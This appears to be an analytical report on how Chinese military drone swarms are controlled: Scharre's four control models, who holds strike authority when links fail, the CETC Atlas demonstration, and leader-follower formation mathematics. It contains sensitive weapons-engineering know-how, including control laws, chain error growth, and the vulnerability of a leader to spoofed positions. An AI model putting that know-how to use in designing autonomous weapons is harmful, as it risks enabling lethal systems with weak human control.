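# Centralized, Leader-Follower and Distributed Control in Chinese Drone Swarm Research

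## What a swarm control architecture is and who can hold targeting authority

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate their actions, with far fewer people in charge than there are aircraft. The swarm's control architecture is how orders and information move among those people and machines, including where sensor data goes, which point in the network assigns tasks, and what takes over when part of the network fails. Armed forces want swarms to search wide areas and to overwhelm air defenses with numbers. In China, the institutions developing swarms for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, include the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense company. In some of their designs, people direct the drones from a ground vehicle. In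 others, lead aircraft guide followers, or the drones reach agreement by exchanging messages.

Targeting authority is the power to decide that an armed swarm will attack a particular object. This is the swarm's most important decision, and it is separate from finding the object and choosing which drone will attack it. In principle, any node could hold this authority. A node is any point in the network that can send, receive or decide, such as a ground station, a crewed aircraft, a lead drone or an ordinary drone.

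### What makes many drones a swarm

In *Swarm Robotics*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) use a broad working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. They found no agreed minimum size, as some experts would accept two machines and others want at least 40. Cooperation matters more than numbers. Intel flew a record 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded them all and the drones decided nothing. A Chinese company had flown 1,108 the year before, allegedly with drones that landed on their own when they fell out of sync, but this is a safety feature and doesn't show cooperation.

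Others define a swarm more narrowly. In a comparison in War on the Rocks, a US online defense magazine, the Red side's drones count as a swarm because they keep a shared picture synchronized over short-range links while jamming cuts them off from headquarters. The Blue side also flies many drones, but they do not count as a swarm because one operator controls many of them or followers trail a leader. By this test, a system that people direct from one command vehicle would not be a swarm, even if its makers call it one. The broad definition is more useful for comparing Chinese designs because it does not specify how the drones coordinate.

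A swarm's links carry orders, positions and sensor data. Orders go from people to drones, or from a lead drone to others. Drones send each other their positions, usually with speed and heading, so that they can hold formation and avoid collisions. Sensor data goes to whichever node has to judge what is on the ground. It may be a one-line report that a truck is at certain coordinates, or live video. Video can need hundreds of times the capacity of a position report, so designers care a lot about which node has to receive it.

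The long link to the ground station can be separate from the short links among the drones, so an opponent may break one and leave the other working. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that radio, Wi-Fi and similar signals are vulnerable to jamming, hacking and spoofing (feeding in false signals). Drones can also coordinate without sending signals, either by watching their neighbors, as fish in a school do, or by all following the same stored plan.

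### Scharre's four models

The American defense analyst Paul Scharre sorted the possible arrangements into four models, from most to least centralized, in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). The example of eight drones searching a valley for one missile launcher illustrates how they differ.

Under centralized control, every drone sends its sensor data to one planner, which assigns the tasks. For example, eight drones send their camera feeds to a vehicle on a ridge. The vehicle divides the valley into eight strips, and when drone 5 films a launcher, the vehicle orders drone 2 to fly there. Because the planner has all the data, it can reach a good plan quickly, but it needs high bandwidth. Scharre warns that detailed plans can prove brittle once the battlefield changes. The planner is also a single point of failure.

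Hierarchical control puts layers between the planner and the drones. Drones 1 and 5 each lead three others. The vehicle sends drone 1 to the north side and drone 5 to the south, and each leader divides its half among its followers. If drone 1 crashes, its three followers stop receiving orders while the southern group carries on. Scharre groups this model with centralized control when he discusses bandwidth, but with decentralized control when he discusses resilience, because a squad leader on the spot can react faster than a distant planner. Which grouping fits a given design depends on how much the leaders have to pass upward.

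In coordination by consensus, the drones message one another and agree on an answer by vote or auction. After drone 5 reports the launcher, each drone bids its distance from the launcher. Drone 2 bids 1.4 kilometers and drone 7 bids 0.9. Every drone passes on the lowest bid it has heard so far, and after a few rounds all eight agree on drone 7, although no single drone collected all the bids. The messages are small, so a low-bandwidth link is enough, but the rounds take time.

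In emergent coordination, the drones don't send each other direct messages, so an opponent has none to jam. Each drone steers away from the neighbors it can see, and the eight drones spread out across the valley much as grazing animals do. Nobody can tell beforehand which drone will be where, and Scharre names this as the drawback of an entirely decentralized swarm.

The four models are an American framework. Scharre wrote for an American series on military robotics, and US analysts have since applied his categories to Chinese work, including patents. Chinese researchers have their own ways of dividing the field. *Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Liu et al., 2020), a review by a team at NUDT, divides the technology into seven areas, with system architecture separate from swarm command and control. The other five are communication networks, decision and planning, the aircraft, swarm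 flight, and swarm safety.

Leader-follower control, in which follower drones set their positions relative to one or more leaders, fits the American frame poorly. The War on the Rocks comparison treats it as a way of imposing hierarchy, while Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list it with consensus as a method drones use to coordinate once they have their tasks. An analyst who calls a Chinese design "hierarchical" may therefore mean only that one drone flies in front and the others hold their positions relative to it.

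### The steps of an attack

All four models describe how drones divide work. None of them determines who approves a strike, because an attack involves a series of decisions, each of which can be made at a different node. Someone sets the mission and the area, and someone defines what type of object counts as a target. A sensor then detects an object, and a person or a program identifies it as that type. A node assigns a drone to the target, and the same node or another approves the strike. Some node may be able to cancel the strike until the last moment.

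The table gives two imaginary swarms of eight drones. Both search the valley in the same way and both use the same auction.

| Step | Swarm A: approval on the ground | Swarm B: approval given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Set mission and area | Commander | Commander |
| Define target type | Commander's staff | Commander's staff, before launch |
| Detect an object | Any drone | Any drone |
| Identify it | Drone proposes, operator confirms | Software on the drone |
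| Assign a drone | The drones, by auction | The drones, by auction |
| Approve the strike | Operator at the ground station | The drones, within limits set before launch |
| Call it off | Operator, while the link holds | Operator, while the link holds |

Swarm A is distributed in flight and centralized in strike approval. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe nearly the same case. A person decides which target to attack and authorizes the swarm as a whole, and the swarm chooses which members to send, using criteria such as distance and payload. They add that engineers use the word "distributed" loosely, sometimes for the division of labor and sometimes for the absence of a central coordinator, so one system can be both distributed and centralized. Scharre also expects different control models to serve different kinds of decision. One person might monitor the vehicles' condition, another set goals,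 and a third approve the use of force.

The early steps also limit the choices left for the later ones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that in ordinary military staffs, an analyst who nominates one target and passes over others narrows the commander's choice. Recognition software on a drone has the same effect, because the operator of swarm A sees only the objects the software has picked out and labeled. If the link has too little bandwidth for images and carries only labels and coordinates, the operator has little reason to refuse. The operator at the ground station then still gives formal approval, but the software on the drones does most of the selection.

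### What happens to authority when its holder is lost

A swarm can lose the node that holds targeting authority when an opponent jams the ground station or shoots down the lead aircraft, or when the drones fly out of range. That authority can then lapse, pass to another node, or remain in effect as a permission given earlier.

Authority lapses if no remaining node may approve a strike. The drones can keep searching, circle, or fly home, but they do not attack until the link returns. Authority passes if another node takes it over, such as a second ground station, a crewed aircraft, or the next drone in a fixed order of succession. It persists if the holder gave permission before the link was lost, for example to attack any launcher of a certain type inside a given valley during the next 20 minutes. Giving permission in advance and within limits is delegation. Military commanders already delegate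 to subordinates, who may decide for themselves within the commander's intent and the rules of engagement.

An attack can go ahead after either a succession or a delegation, but only a succession puts a person in a position to judge the situation again. An officer who takes over at a second ground station can look at the valley and refuse to attack. Under a delegation, the swarm acts on a permission that an officer gave earlier. If a bus has pulled up beside the launcher in the 20 minutes since, the swarm will not account for it unless its software can recognize a bus and the limits provide for one.

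When a lead drone fails and its followers pick another to steer by, the new leader takes over the front position in the formation. It takes over targeting authority as well only if the designers built the system that way, so a description of a new drone taking the lead in flight is not evidence that targeting authority moved with it.

Link loss also affects the last step of an attack more severely than the others. If jamming starts after an operator has approved a strike, the operator can no longer cancel it, unless the drone is designed to break off when it loses contact with the ground. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use bandwidth when it is available and switch to decentralized decisions when it is not. He leaves open whether those decisions should include approving force, although a swarm that decentralizes only its flight planning is a very different weapon from one that decentralizes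 everything.

### The Chinese scale of human involvement

Chinese writers distinguish three levels of human involvement, according to an April 2025 paper by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center. With the human in the loop, people operate the drone. With the human on the loop, they supervise it and step in when necessary. With the human outside the loop, the drone acts on its own understanding of the command.

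The terms resemble those in the English-language debate on autonomous weapons but do not match them exactly. In English, "in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each attack, while the Chinese definition depends on who operates the machine. A drone that flies itself but needs a person's approval to fire would be "in the loop" by the common English usage and probably "on the loop" by the Chinese one. Even "outside the loop", a person still gives a command that sets the mission and perhaps the type of target.

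A swarm's position on the scale can also change during a flight. If an opponent jams the ground link of a human-supervised swarm, the supervisors can no longer step in, and unless the drones stop what they are doing, the supervisors are outside the loop. Chinese military writers disagree about where strike decisions should fall on the scale.

### What the evidence can show

Technical papers are the best guide to how a design works. They usually give the network, the equations and the test conditions, so a reader can trace what each drone sends to which others. But engineers writing about formation flight have no reason to mention strike approval, so its omission doesn't show whether a person approves strikes. Publication also doesn't show that PLA units fly the design.

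Patents can describe the path of a command in just as much detail. But an applicant need not have built or flown the system, so a count of patents measures what inventors want to protect and is weak evidence of which systems work.

State television footage proves, at most, that certain aircraft exist and flew on an occasion that officials chose to film. It does not show the control software, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli hold that without knowing the algorithms, it can be hard to tell a swarm from a group of drones that do not coordinate with one another.

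*China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025), by the US defense research organization CNA, describes a reported flight test in June 2025 of the Jiu Tian, a drone "mothership" with a 25-meter wingspan that can release 100 to 150 loitering munitions (small armed drones that circle before they dive on a target). An accompanying representation from Chinese state television shows roughly what the aircraft looks like, but not whether people on the ground, the mothership or the munitions would choose what to hit. The report also says that in August the PLA tested drone swarms and "robot wolves", which are four-legged ground robots, in a simulated urban battle, and that it "apparently fielded" some of that summer's systems. That would be a real change from 2020, when Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judged that no military swarm was yet operational, but the evidence does not confirm it.

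Foreign analysts add breadth because they read many Chinese sources side by side. CNA (2025), in a separate study published in July, examined writings from 2020 to 2024 by PLA specialists and others in the Chinese defense community. It concluded that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms with an invasion of Taiwan in mind and could use them in an amphibious assault or a blockade. The study is good evidence of what Chinese specialists think swarms are for, but much weaker evidence of what a PLA commander may order or what a drone's software permits, because specialists write to persuade as well as to describe. When an American analyst labels a Chinese design "consensus", the word may be the analyst's own, and only the original paper or patent can show which node does what.

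## Atlas: a swarm directed from one command vehicle

Atlas is CETC's system for launching a swarm of fixed-wing drones from trucks. Of the publicly shown Chinese designs, it seems closest to control from the ground, because a single command vehicle reportedly manages up to 96 drones. On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) aired a full demonstration that ended in a strike at a test range. The coverage describes the vehicles and the launch in fair detail but leaves out who approved the strike.

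### From mass flights to a truck launcher

CETC's swarm work goes back at least to November 2016, when the company, Tsinghua University and the firm Posong Technology presented a formation of 67 small fixed-wing drones. According to *Swarms at War*, a 2017 China Brief article by the analyst Elsa Kania, these drones coordinated over "dynamic centerless networks", so messages did not have to pass through a fixed hub. Media reports at the time included a computer-generated sequence of the swarm finding a missile launcher and diving on it. In June 2017 CETC flew 119 catapult-launched drones in complex formations. China Brief noted that the big Chinese tests seemed deliberately to follow American ones with larger numbers of drones. The totals may therefore owe as much to rivalry as to military need.

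In October 2020 CETC released footage of a truck-mounted drone launcher. *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*, Tate's report for the defense publisher Janes, describes a 48-tube launcher on a six-wheeled Dongfeng Mengshi armored vehicle. Civilian helicopters also launched some of the drones in the footage. Several drones formed a small swarm and made a simulated attack on a mock target while sending imagery back to the operator. Some accounts say the test used 200 drones, but Tate gives no total, and "small swarm" hardly suggests 200. The Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* expected the vehicle to enter PLA service shortly afterwards.

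Swarm-1 (the High Mobility Swarm Weapon System) also launches 48 fixed-wing drones, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, a repost of another outlet's news story. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) describes a January 2026 CCTV broadcast about jamming in which NUDT researchers appeared with drones from this vehicle. The 2020 vehicle may be an early Swarm-1, though neither account connects them. Swarm-1's successor, Swarm-2, debuted at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 and is now the launch vehicle for Atlas.

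### The vehicles and the numbers

CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the text and shot list that the broadcaster published with its footage, describes a system made up of the Swarm-2 ground combat vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. One Swarm-2 carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds to keep them safely apart. Launching all 48 therefore takes about two minutes and 20 seconds, so the first drones have to wait in the air for the last, or the swarm has to attack in a stream.

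Crews can change the launch order to suit the mission. Reconnaissance drones can go first to look for targets, or jamming drones can fly ahead of the attack drones to suppress defenses. The drone family includes several sizes. The smallest weighs 10 kilograms and is cheap enough to launch in large numbers, a medium model has a carbon-fiber body for longer flights, and a larger one carries heavier payloads.

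State media have described the 96-drone limit in two ways. CCTV said a single operator can control up to 96 drones. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), which relays a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, also gives 96 as the limit for a single command vehicle. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, this means two launch vehicles feed one control point. No account describes the command vehicle's crew, which may include more than one person. For example, an operator who manages the flight might work beside an officer who approves strikes.

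It is also unclear whether 96 drones flew on the day. CCTV's shot list mentions drones in flight, screens that show the swarm and an animation, but gives no count. The figure of 96 is best read as a capacity that CETC claims. The strike needed far fewer drones, since the engineer who commented on it described one drone closing on one target.

### The strike at the test range

CCTV's release is short. The fullest account of the order of events is FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, a machine transcript of an English-dubbed version of the broadcast on a video site. The transcript has obvious errors, such as "swarm-to-ground vehicle" for Swarm-2, so its exact wording is unreliable, but the sequence is clear enough.

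Staff at the range had set out three similar-looking targets in a designated strike zone, and the presenter then announced the task of neutralizing the command vehicle among them. People had therefore chosen what to attack before any drone surveyed the range. The software had to identify which of the three objects was the command vehicle, a much narrower task than deciding what in the area to attack.

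After the launch cover opened, Zhang Wei, an engineer at CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute, said the swarm had autonomously identified the command vehicle. He announced the strike and turned to video from one drone, which had locked on and was approaching. The footage then showed a drone hitting the target.

The accounts disagree about when the system identified its target, a command vehicle. CCTV's written summary puts the identification before the launch, while EurAsian Times puts it after. The order affects how much control people had over the attack. If the identification came first, some other sensor or drones already in the air found the target, and the crew had a natural moment to check the result before committing weapons. If it came afterwards, the attack drones may have been close to the target by the time anyone on the ground could see the result.

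The announcement also doesn't make clear whether people or the system started the strike. In CCTV's translation Zhang says, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike", which suggests that people started it. In the dubbed version the system initiates the strike sequence. Chinese sentences often omit the subject, so the translators may have had to supply one. "Autonomous" may mean only that the drone steered itself onto the target after an operator approved the attack, or it may mean that nobody approved this attack separately.

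The table follows the steps of the attack, with the launch and the final approach added.

| Step | Who did it on 25 March | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Set the mission and the strike zone | People | The presenter gave the task beforehand |
| Define the target | People | The task named the command vehicle |
| Launch the drones | Not stated | CCTV credits "the system" |
| Detect the three objects | The system, by "coordinated reconnaissance" | CCTV does not name the sensors |
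| Identify the command vehicle | Software, on the drones according to Zhang | Zhang's commentary |
| Assign a drone to it | Not stated | No account covers this step |
| Approve the strike | Not stated | No account covers this step |
| Steer onto the target | The drone | Zhang's commentary and the drone's video |
| Call off the strike | Not stated | No account mentions this option |

Zhang could show a live first-person view from the drone, so the link had enough bandwidth to send images of the target to people on the ground. The 2020 test had also sent imagery to the operator. A person could therefore have looked at the target and approved or refused the attack. But one operator could not watch video from 96 drones at once, so a person or software would have to choose which feeds to show.

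The staged test cannot show who has the power to refuse a strike, because everyone at the range wanted the strike to happen. A more useful demonstration would have included an attack that the operator had to stop, for example because a civilian truck had moved next to the target. The test was also weak evidence that the recognition software works, because a random choice among the three objects would be right one time in three, and CCTV showed only one success. CCTV did not report how many attempts the team made or whether the engineers had trained the software on pictures of that vehicle.

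Much of the foreign coverage makes the demonstration look better established than it is. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational*, a trade-press analysis, took the three-second launch interval as further evidence of operational maturity. The interval is evidence of a working launch mechanism, but not of how the drones would perform against jamming or an air defense crew. This analysis and the other foreign articles all rely on CCTV and the Global Times, so their agreement adds no confirmation. SlashGear points out that everything known about Atlas comes from state media and state-affiliated experts, and that nobody has independently verified its capabilities.

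### How centralized Atlas is

The single command vehicle fits Scharre's centralized model, as does the CCTV presenters' comparison to a person flying nearly 100 kites on one line.

An Atlas operator could not steer 96 aircraft the way a flier steers a kite through its line. At 10 seconds per drone, giving each one a single instruction would take 16 minutes. The operator must be giving orders to the whole swarm or to groups within it, while computers work out what each aircraft does. Those computers could be in the command vehicle, which would make Atlas centralized in Scharre's sense, or on the drones, which would make most of the control distributed.

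Official descriptions suggest that the drones handle some of the control themselves. CCTV reported that the control algorithms give each drone a "smart brain", which the drones use to communicate, share information and adjust their positions in real time. They also correct for disturbances in the air and avoid collisions by themselves. These are all flying tasks, and even a strictly centralized swarm might leave them to the aircraft, because a correction routed through a truck could arrive too late to prevent a crash.

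Task allocation is the better test of whether control is distributed. The presenter in FindTube's transcript describes the swarm in three layers: the upper drones contain the area, the middle ones search and circle around what they are tracking, and the lower ones wait in reserve. When the swarm loses a drone or the mission changes, a reserve drone immediately takes the empty place. The drones could decide this by auction among themselves, or a program in the command vehicle could equally well detect the gap and send an order. The two would look the same on television as long as the link held, and CCTV did not show what happens to the reserve drones when the link fails.

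Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military affairs commentator, says the Atlas drones recognize targets, allocate tasks and plan routes independently, according to *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), a summary of the coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. UNITED24 Media's *China Tests Drone Swarm System Capable of 100 UAVs* gives his reason, which is that people would find these tasks hard to manage alone in complex combat. That is a plausible reason for automation, but it applies equally to a computer in the command vehicle. Wang spoke to the Global Times as an outside expert, and nothing in either summary suggests that he had seen the software. He does not list strike approval among the drones' tasks.

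CETC's own institute published an article on 6 September 2026 about what makes a swarm effective. It discusses Chinese swarms in general and does not set out how Atlas works. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarized it for the Global Times. The institute warned that many people are easily impressed by the sight of hundreds of drones flying together, and proposed judging a swarm by five capabilities instead:

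- **Survivability.** Swarms of similar drones can recover by themselves from combat losses, broken communications and interference, through decentralized networking. Mixed swarms that work across air, land and sea still struggle where an opponent denies them their signals.
- **Situational awareness.** Several drones combine their data to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions, but small targets against a cluttered background remain difficult.
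- **Planning and decision-making.** Large fixed-wing swarms can change formation, plan paths and allocate tasks dynamically. The institute describes adapting tactics against an active opponent as still under exploration.
- **Mission execution.** Swarms can cover the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment, with gaps in joint operations with other services.
- **Learning.** Swarms have moved from fixed programs to improvement through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, but they do not yet evolve fully by themselves in operation.

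The institute develops swarms itself, and Liang's summary gives no test results for its claims. The weaknesses it admits are more informative, because a developer has little reason to invent them. By the institute's account, Chinese swarms can already deal well with three vehicle targets at a prepared range, but not with small objects in clutter or an enemy who reacts. The institute also expects mixed swarms to become viable only after further breakthroughs, which seems to conflict with CCTV's picture of small, medium and large drones complementing one another. It may mainly mean mixtures of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

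None of the five capabilities covers the role of human commanders. "Decision-making" here means choosing formations, paths and tasks, so a swarm could score well on all five whether or not an officer approved its strikes.

The term "decentralized networking" does not settle whether Atlas is centralized either, because a network without a hub can still carry orders from a single commander. The same is true of the centerless networks of 2016. On the public evidence, Atlas's mission orders are centralized, since people set the task, and its formation flying is distributed. Atlas's makers have not explained where the software that assigns drones to targets runs.

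### If the command vehicle is destroyed

A single command vehicle is an obvious target. The demonstration's organizers evidently agree, since they assigned the swarm a command vehicle to find and hit. Neither CCTV's release nor the foreign accounts of it describe what Atlas would do if an opponent destroyed its own command vehicle.

The reserve layer replaces lost drones, but a drone that moves up to fill a gap does not become a commander. The September article claims recovery from "communication disruptions", which might include the loss of the ground link. Recovery could mean that the drones reroute messages among themselves, continue the search, or complete an attack. The institute did not specify which, and it did not mention the loss of a command vehicle.

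*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, quotes CETC engineers on state television as claiming that the Atlas drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and without human controls. In FindTube's transcript of what is apparently the same broadcast, the speaker says the aim is for drones to understand their teammates' intentions without communication signals, navigate without satellites, and "ultimately" cooperate at large scale without human control. If the transcript is right, CETC described a research program, and the think tank reported it as a finished capability. A machine transcript of a dubbed film is poor evidence for the exact tense of a sentence. Still, the transcript's version fits better with the CETC institute's admission in September that its field still has to work on autonomous coordination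 and resistance to jamming.

The effect of losing the command vehicle would depend on when it happened. If it were lost before launch, the drones might never leave their tubes, unless the crew of a Swarm-2 can fire them without it. No account covers that possibility or mentions a second command vehicle that could take over a swarm in flight. A drone that has already locked on and steers itself would probably hit its target even if the command vehicle were lost.

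The design matters most while the drones are searching and have not yet attacked. On 25 March the swarm had an order to neutralize a command vehicle inside a marked zone. If the drones store that order and need nothing more, they have been delegated the authority to strike and could attack even after losing their own command vehicle. If each dive needs a signal from their command vehicle, they lose that authority when they lose the vehicle. The successful strike CCTV filmed is consistent with either design.

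## Leader-follower formations and the loss of the leader

In a leader-follower formation, one or more drones fly the route and the rest keep their places relative to them, so a ground station has to steer only the leaders. In a 2017 review from Tianjin University, *Research status and development of multi UAV coordinated formation flight control*, Zong, Wang and colleagues counted this among the most common ways to fly several drones in formation. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) *A Comprehensive Review of UAV Formation Control from a Mission-Driven Perspective* (2026), from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, still lists it among the four main methods.

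Chinese engineers often call the leader and follower drones *zhangji* and *liaoji*, the words for lead aircraft and wingman in a crewed fighter formation. These terms can mislead, because the lead pilot in a crewed formation also commands the attack, while a lead drone may only supply a position for the others to steer by.

### The control law

Each follower does two things many times a second. It works out where it should be, and then it steers to close the gap.

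Call the leader's position (X, Y), in meters east and north of some fixed point, and its heading ψ (the Greek letter psi), in degrees clockwise from north. The follower stores an offset made of two numbers: f is the distance it should keep ahead of the leader, and r is the distance it should keep to the leader's right. Negative values mean behind and left. The follower's desired position (x, y), its "slot", is then:

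x = X + f · sin ψ + r · cos ψ

y = Y + f · cos ψ − r · sin ψ

The sines and cosines rotate the offset to match the leader's heading, so "50 meters to the right" means 50 meters to the leader's right, whichever way it is facing.

In this example, five drones fly in a V with drone 1, the leader, in front at (1000, 2000). The table gives the slots when the leader heads north (ψ = 0°) and east (ψ = 90°) at that position.

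| Drone | f | r | Slot, leader heading north | Slot, leader heading east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leader) | 0 | 0 | (1000, 2000) | (1000, 2000) |
| 2 | −50 | −50 | (950, 1950) | (950, 2050) |
| 3 | −50 | 50 | (1050, 1950) | (950, 1950) |
| 4 | −100 | −100 | (900, 1900) | (900, 2100) |
| 5 | −100 | 100 | (1100, 1900) | (900, 1900) |

The leader has only changed direction, but the slots of drones 4 and 5 have each moved 200 meters. A real fixed-wing leader turns along an arc, which spreads this movement over time. At 20 meters per second and about 6 degrees of turn per second, the arc has a radius of 200 meters and the quarter turn takes 16 seconds. To hold the V exactly, drone 4 on the outside of the turn must fly at about 32 meters per second, and drone 5 on the inside at about 14. The speed range of a small fixed-wing drone may not cover both. Designers can limit how sharply the leader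 turns or let the followers drift out of formation for a while.

*Formation Control for UAVs Using a Flux Guided Approach* (2021) says that the main drawback of a single leader is that its direction of travel fixes the orientation of the whole formation. This is awkward when the drones should keep facing a target while the leader maneuvers.

A follower can steer by a simple rule, v = u + k · e, where v is the velocity it commands, u is the velocity of its slot, e is the gap from the drone to its slot, and k sets how hard the drone corrects. Suppose the leader flies north at 20 meters per second, drone 3 is 8 meters behind its slot, and k is 0.5 per second. Drone 3 then flies at 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 24 meters per second. If it responds at once, the gap shrinks to about 5 meters after one second and 3 meters after two. This is an ordinary tracking problem in classical control theory, which Zong and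 colleagues count among the method's strengths because engineers can use existing tools.

### How errors grow along a chain

In the example, all four followers follow drone 1 directly. They could instead form a chain, in which drone 2 follows drone 1, drone 3 follows drone 2, and so on to drone 5. A chain needs only short-range links, which suits a long formation or one that needs to transmit at low power. However, each drone copies the errors of the drone ahead and adds its own.

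Suppose every drone misjudges the position of the drone it follows by 1 meter. If all the others follow drone 1 directly, each is 1 meter out of place. In the chain, drone 5 is four links from drone 1, so it is 4 meters out of place if the errors all point the same way. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of links, to 2 meters for drone 5.

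Delay adds up in the same way. If a position report is 0.2 seconds old and the drones fly at 20 meters per second, a follower that ignores the delay trails 4 meters behind its slot. Drone 5 in the chain trails by 16 meters. Followers can compensate by projecting the report forward, but the projection fails when the leader starts to turn.

Overshoot is worse because it multiplies. If the leader swings 5 meters to one side and each follower, in correcting, swings 20 percent further than the drone ahead of it, drone 5 swings 5 × 1.2⁴, or about 10 meters, and a tenth follower would swing about 31. If each follower instead swings 20 percent less than the drone ahead, drone 5 swings only about 2 meters. A long chain is therefore safe only if every follower reduces the disturbance.

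Designers can also have drones relay the leader's data from one to the next. Zong and colleagues describe a 2012 method from the University of Pennsylvania in which each drone obtains the leader's state through the drones it communicates with. Relaying should keep position errors from adding up, since every drone steers by the same original data, though each relay still adds a delay.

A chain also has more than one leader that can fail. If drone 3 crashes, drones 4 and 5 have no leader to follow, although drone 1 is still flying.

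### Variants in Chinese work

In the arrangement that the Air Force Engineering University review calls centralized, a single leader communicates with every follower, and the followers do not communicate with one another. Followers can cope with a poor link by estimating the leader's position. According to Zong and colleagues, a team at NUDT simulated this in 2015 for blocked and delayed communications. Designers can also base a follower's offset from the leader on air combat practice. The same review cites a 2009 study from Fudan University that treats the pair as the basic unit and recommends placing the wingman roughly level with the leader at high altitude and 30 to 60 degrees behind at low altitude.

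A large formation can divide into groups, each with its own leader, while the leaders coordinate among themselves. NUDT's 21-drone test, in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019), put two leaders and five followers in each group. In another version, each follower computes its position from several leaders at once. With three leaders at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), a follower might weight their positions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts it at (40, 40). If the third leader moves to (0, 200), the follower moves to (40, 80), and the formation stretches without anyone sending the follower a command. Such formations can narrow to pass through a gap or rotate, but a follower that stops receiving the position of one of its three leaders can no longer compute its own.

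*Rapid networking method of multi-task UAV swarm based on leader-follower model* (Gao, Jiang and Xu, 2022) proposes an algorithm in which neighboring drones exchange messages to select a leader for each task and build a network around it. Such a leader is tied more closely to the division of work than one that only flies in front.

A virtual leader is a computed point, and every drone applies the control law to that point. In the simplest case, each drone stores the same route and the same clock. If the route puts the point at (1000, 2000) at time zero and moves it north at 20 meters per second, every drone can calculate, without receiving a transmission, that it will be at (1000, 2600) after 30 seconds. An enemy cannot shoot down the point, and Zong and colleagues write that the approach avoids the collapse that follows when a real leader fails. They also write that it is highly accurate,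 because the drones feed their formation errors back into the controller.

They object that the drones need good communications and a lot of computing power if they have to compute the reference point together and track their neighbors' positions, rather than just follow a stored route. This makes the formation less reliable. The formation also has to move as a rigid body, which makes obstacles hard to avoid.

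**Layers copied from birds.** He, Chen and colleagues at the PLA Army Engineering University and Beihang University in Beijing reviewed this work in *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (2024). They sort research on flocks into internal structure, interaction and behavior, and derive a type of drone control from each. Layered control comes from internal structure. The biological studies they draw on include work on leadership ranks in pigeon flocks, flocks that switch between hierarchical and egalitarian flight depending on the route, and faster birds becoming leaders.

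In a layered flock, some members lead more than others. One model that He and colleagues cite starts from the Vicsek model, in which each member adopts the average heading of its neighbors, but gives some neighbors more weight. For example, if drone 5 weights the headings of drones 1, 2 and 3 at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they fly at 90, 80 and 70 degrees, drone 5 flies at 83 degrees. If drone 1 disappears, drone 5 rescales the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and turns slightly, to 76 degrees, without needing to pick a new leader.

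Duan Haibin's team at Beihang has worked on this for a decade or more. According to Zong and colleagues, in 2015 the team simulated a close formation, using pigeon behavior to define which drone follows which. A later model by Qiu and Duan imitates the way pigeons switch between hierarchical and egalitarian flight. In it, a limited number of informed drones lead a mixed swarm past obstacles. Such a swarm may therefore survive losing any one of its informed drones. If it loses them all, the others can stay together but have no information about where to go.

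### The case for a leader, and the main objection

According to the Air Force Engineering University review, the method has a simple structure, is easy to implement and needs little computing. Zong and colleagues add that it saves energy and communication. If a leader broadcasts its position five times a second, the formation needs five messages a second whether it has five drones or 96, provided all of them can hear the leader. If all 96 drones broadcast at the same rate, the total would be 480. The formation is also easy to steer, since a person who redirects the leader redirects all the drones.

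However, the whole formation depends on the leader. Both Chinese reviews note this, and the 2026 review warns that the control structure may collapse if the leader drops out. The leader may also transmit the most, which would help an enemy find it.

A deceived leader is a harder problem than a silent one because it keeps sending regular messages. If an attacker feeds the leader false satellite positions, it flies the wrong way and the followers hold formation behind it. The Air Force Engineering University review covers defenses that detect and isolate a corrupted drone, and others that discard extreme values among the reports a drone receives. Discarding extreme values requires several reports to compare, so it doesn't help a follower that receives reports from only one leader.

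Followers can fail too, and a leader that receives no information from them will not slow down. Zong and colleagues describe an Iranian team's solution, which sends the followers' state back to the leader. The team tested it in a simulation of four quadrotors carrying a load. The feedback requires extra messages, which reduces the communication savings of leader-follower control.

### When the leader disappears

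Defenders of the method reply that a formation can replace its leader. A replacement takes several steps.

A follower usually detects the loss of its leader when the leader's messages stop arriving. Suppose the leader sends five messages a second and radio noise destroys one in five at random. Followers that declared the leader lost after three consecutive missed messages would raise a false alarm about every 30 seconds. Waiting for ten would cut false alarms to about one every four weeks, but detection would take two seconds. If jamming destroyed half the messages, the ten-message rule would give a false alarm about every seven minutes. Real jamming tends to destroy messages in bursts, which makes false alarms more frequent.

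While they wait, the followers can assume that the leader has kept its last speed and heading. If it was turning at 6 degrees a second, their estimate of its position is off by about 4 meters after two seconds and 25 meters after five. Waiting longer makes the decision more reliable but loosens the formation.

The other drones also can't tell whether a silent drone 1 has crashed, had a radio failure, or is flying normally behind a hill. If it regains contact after drone 2 has taken over, the formation has two leaders. One remedy, familiar from computer networks, is to number each period of leadership and have a leader step down when it hears a higher number than its own.

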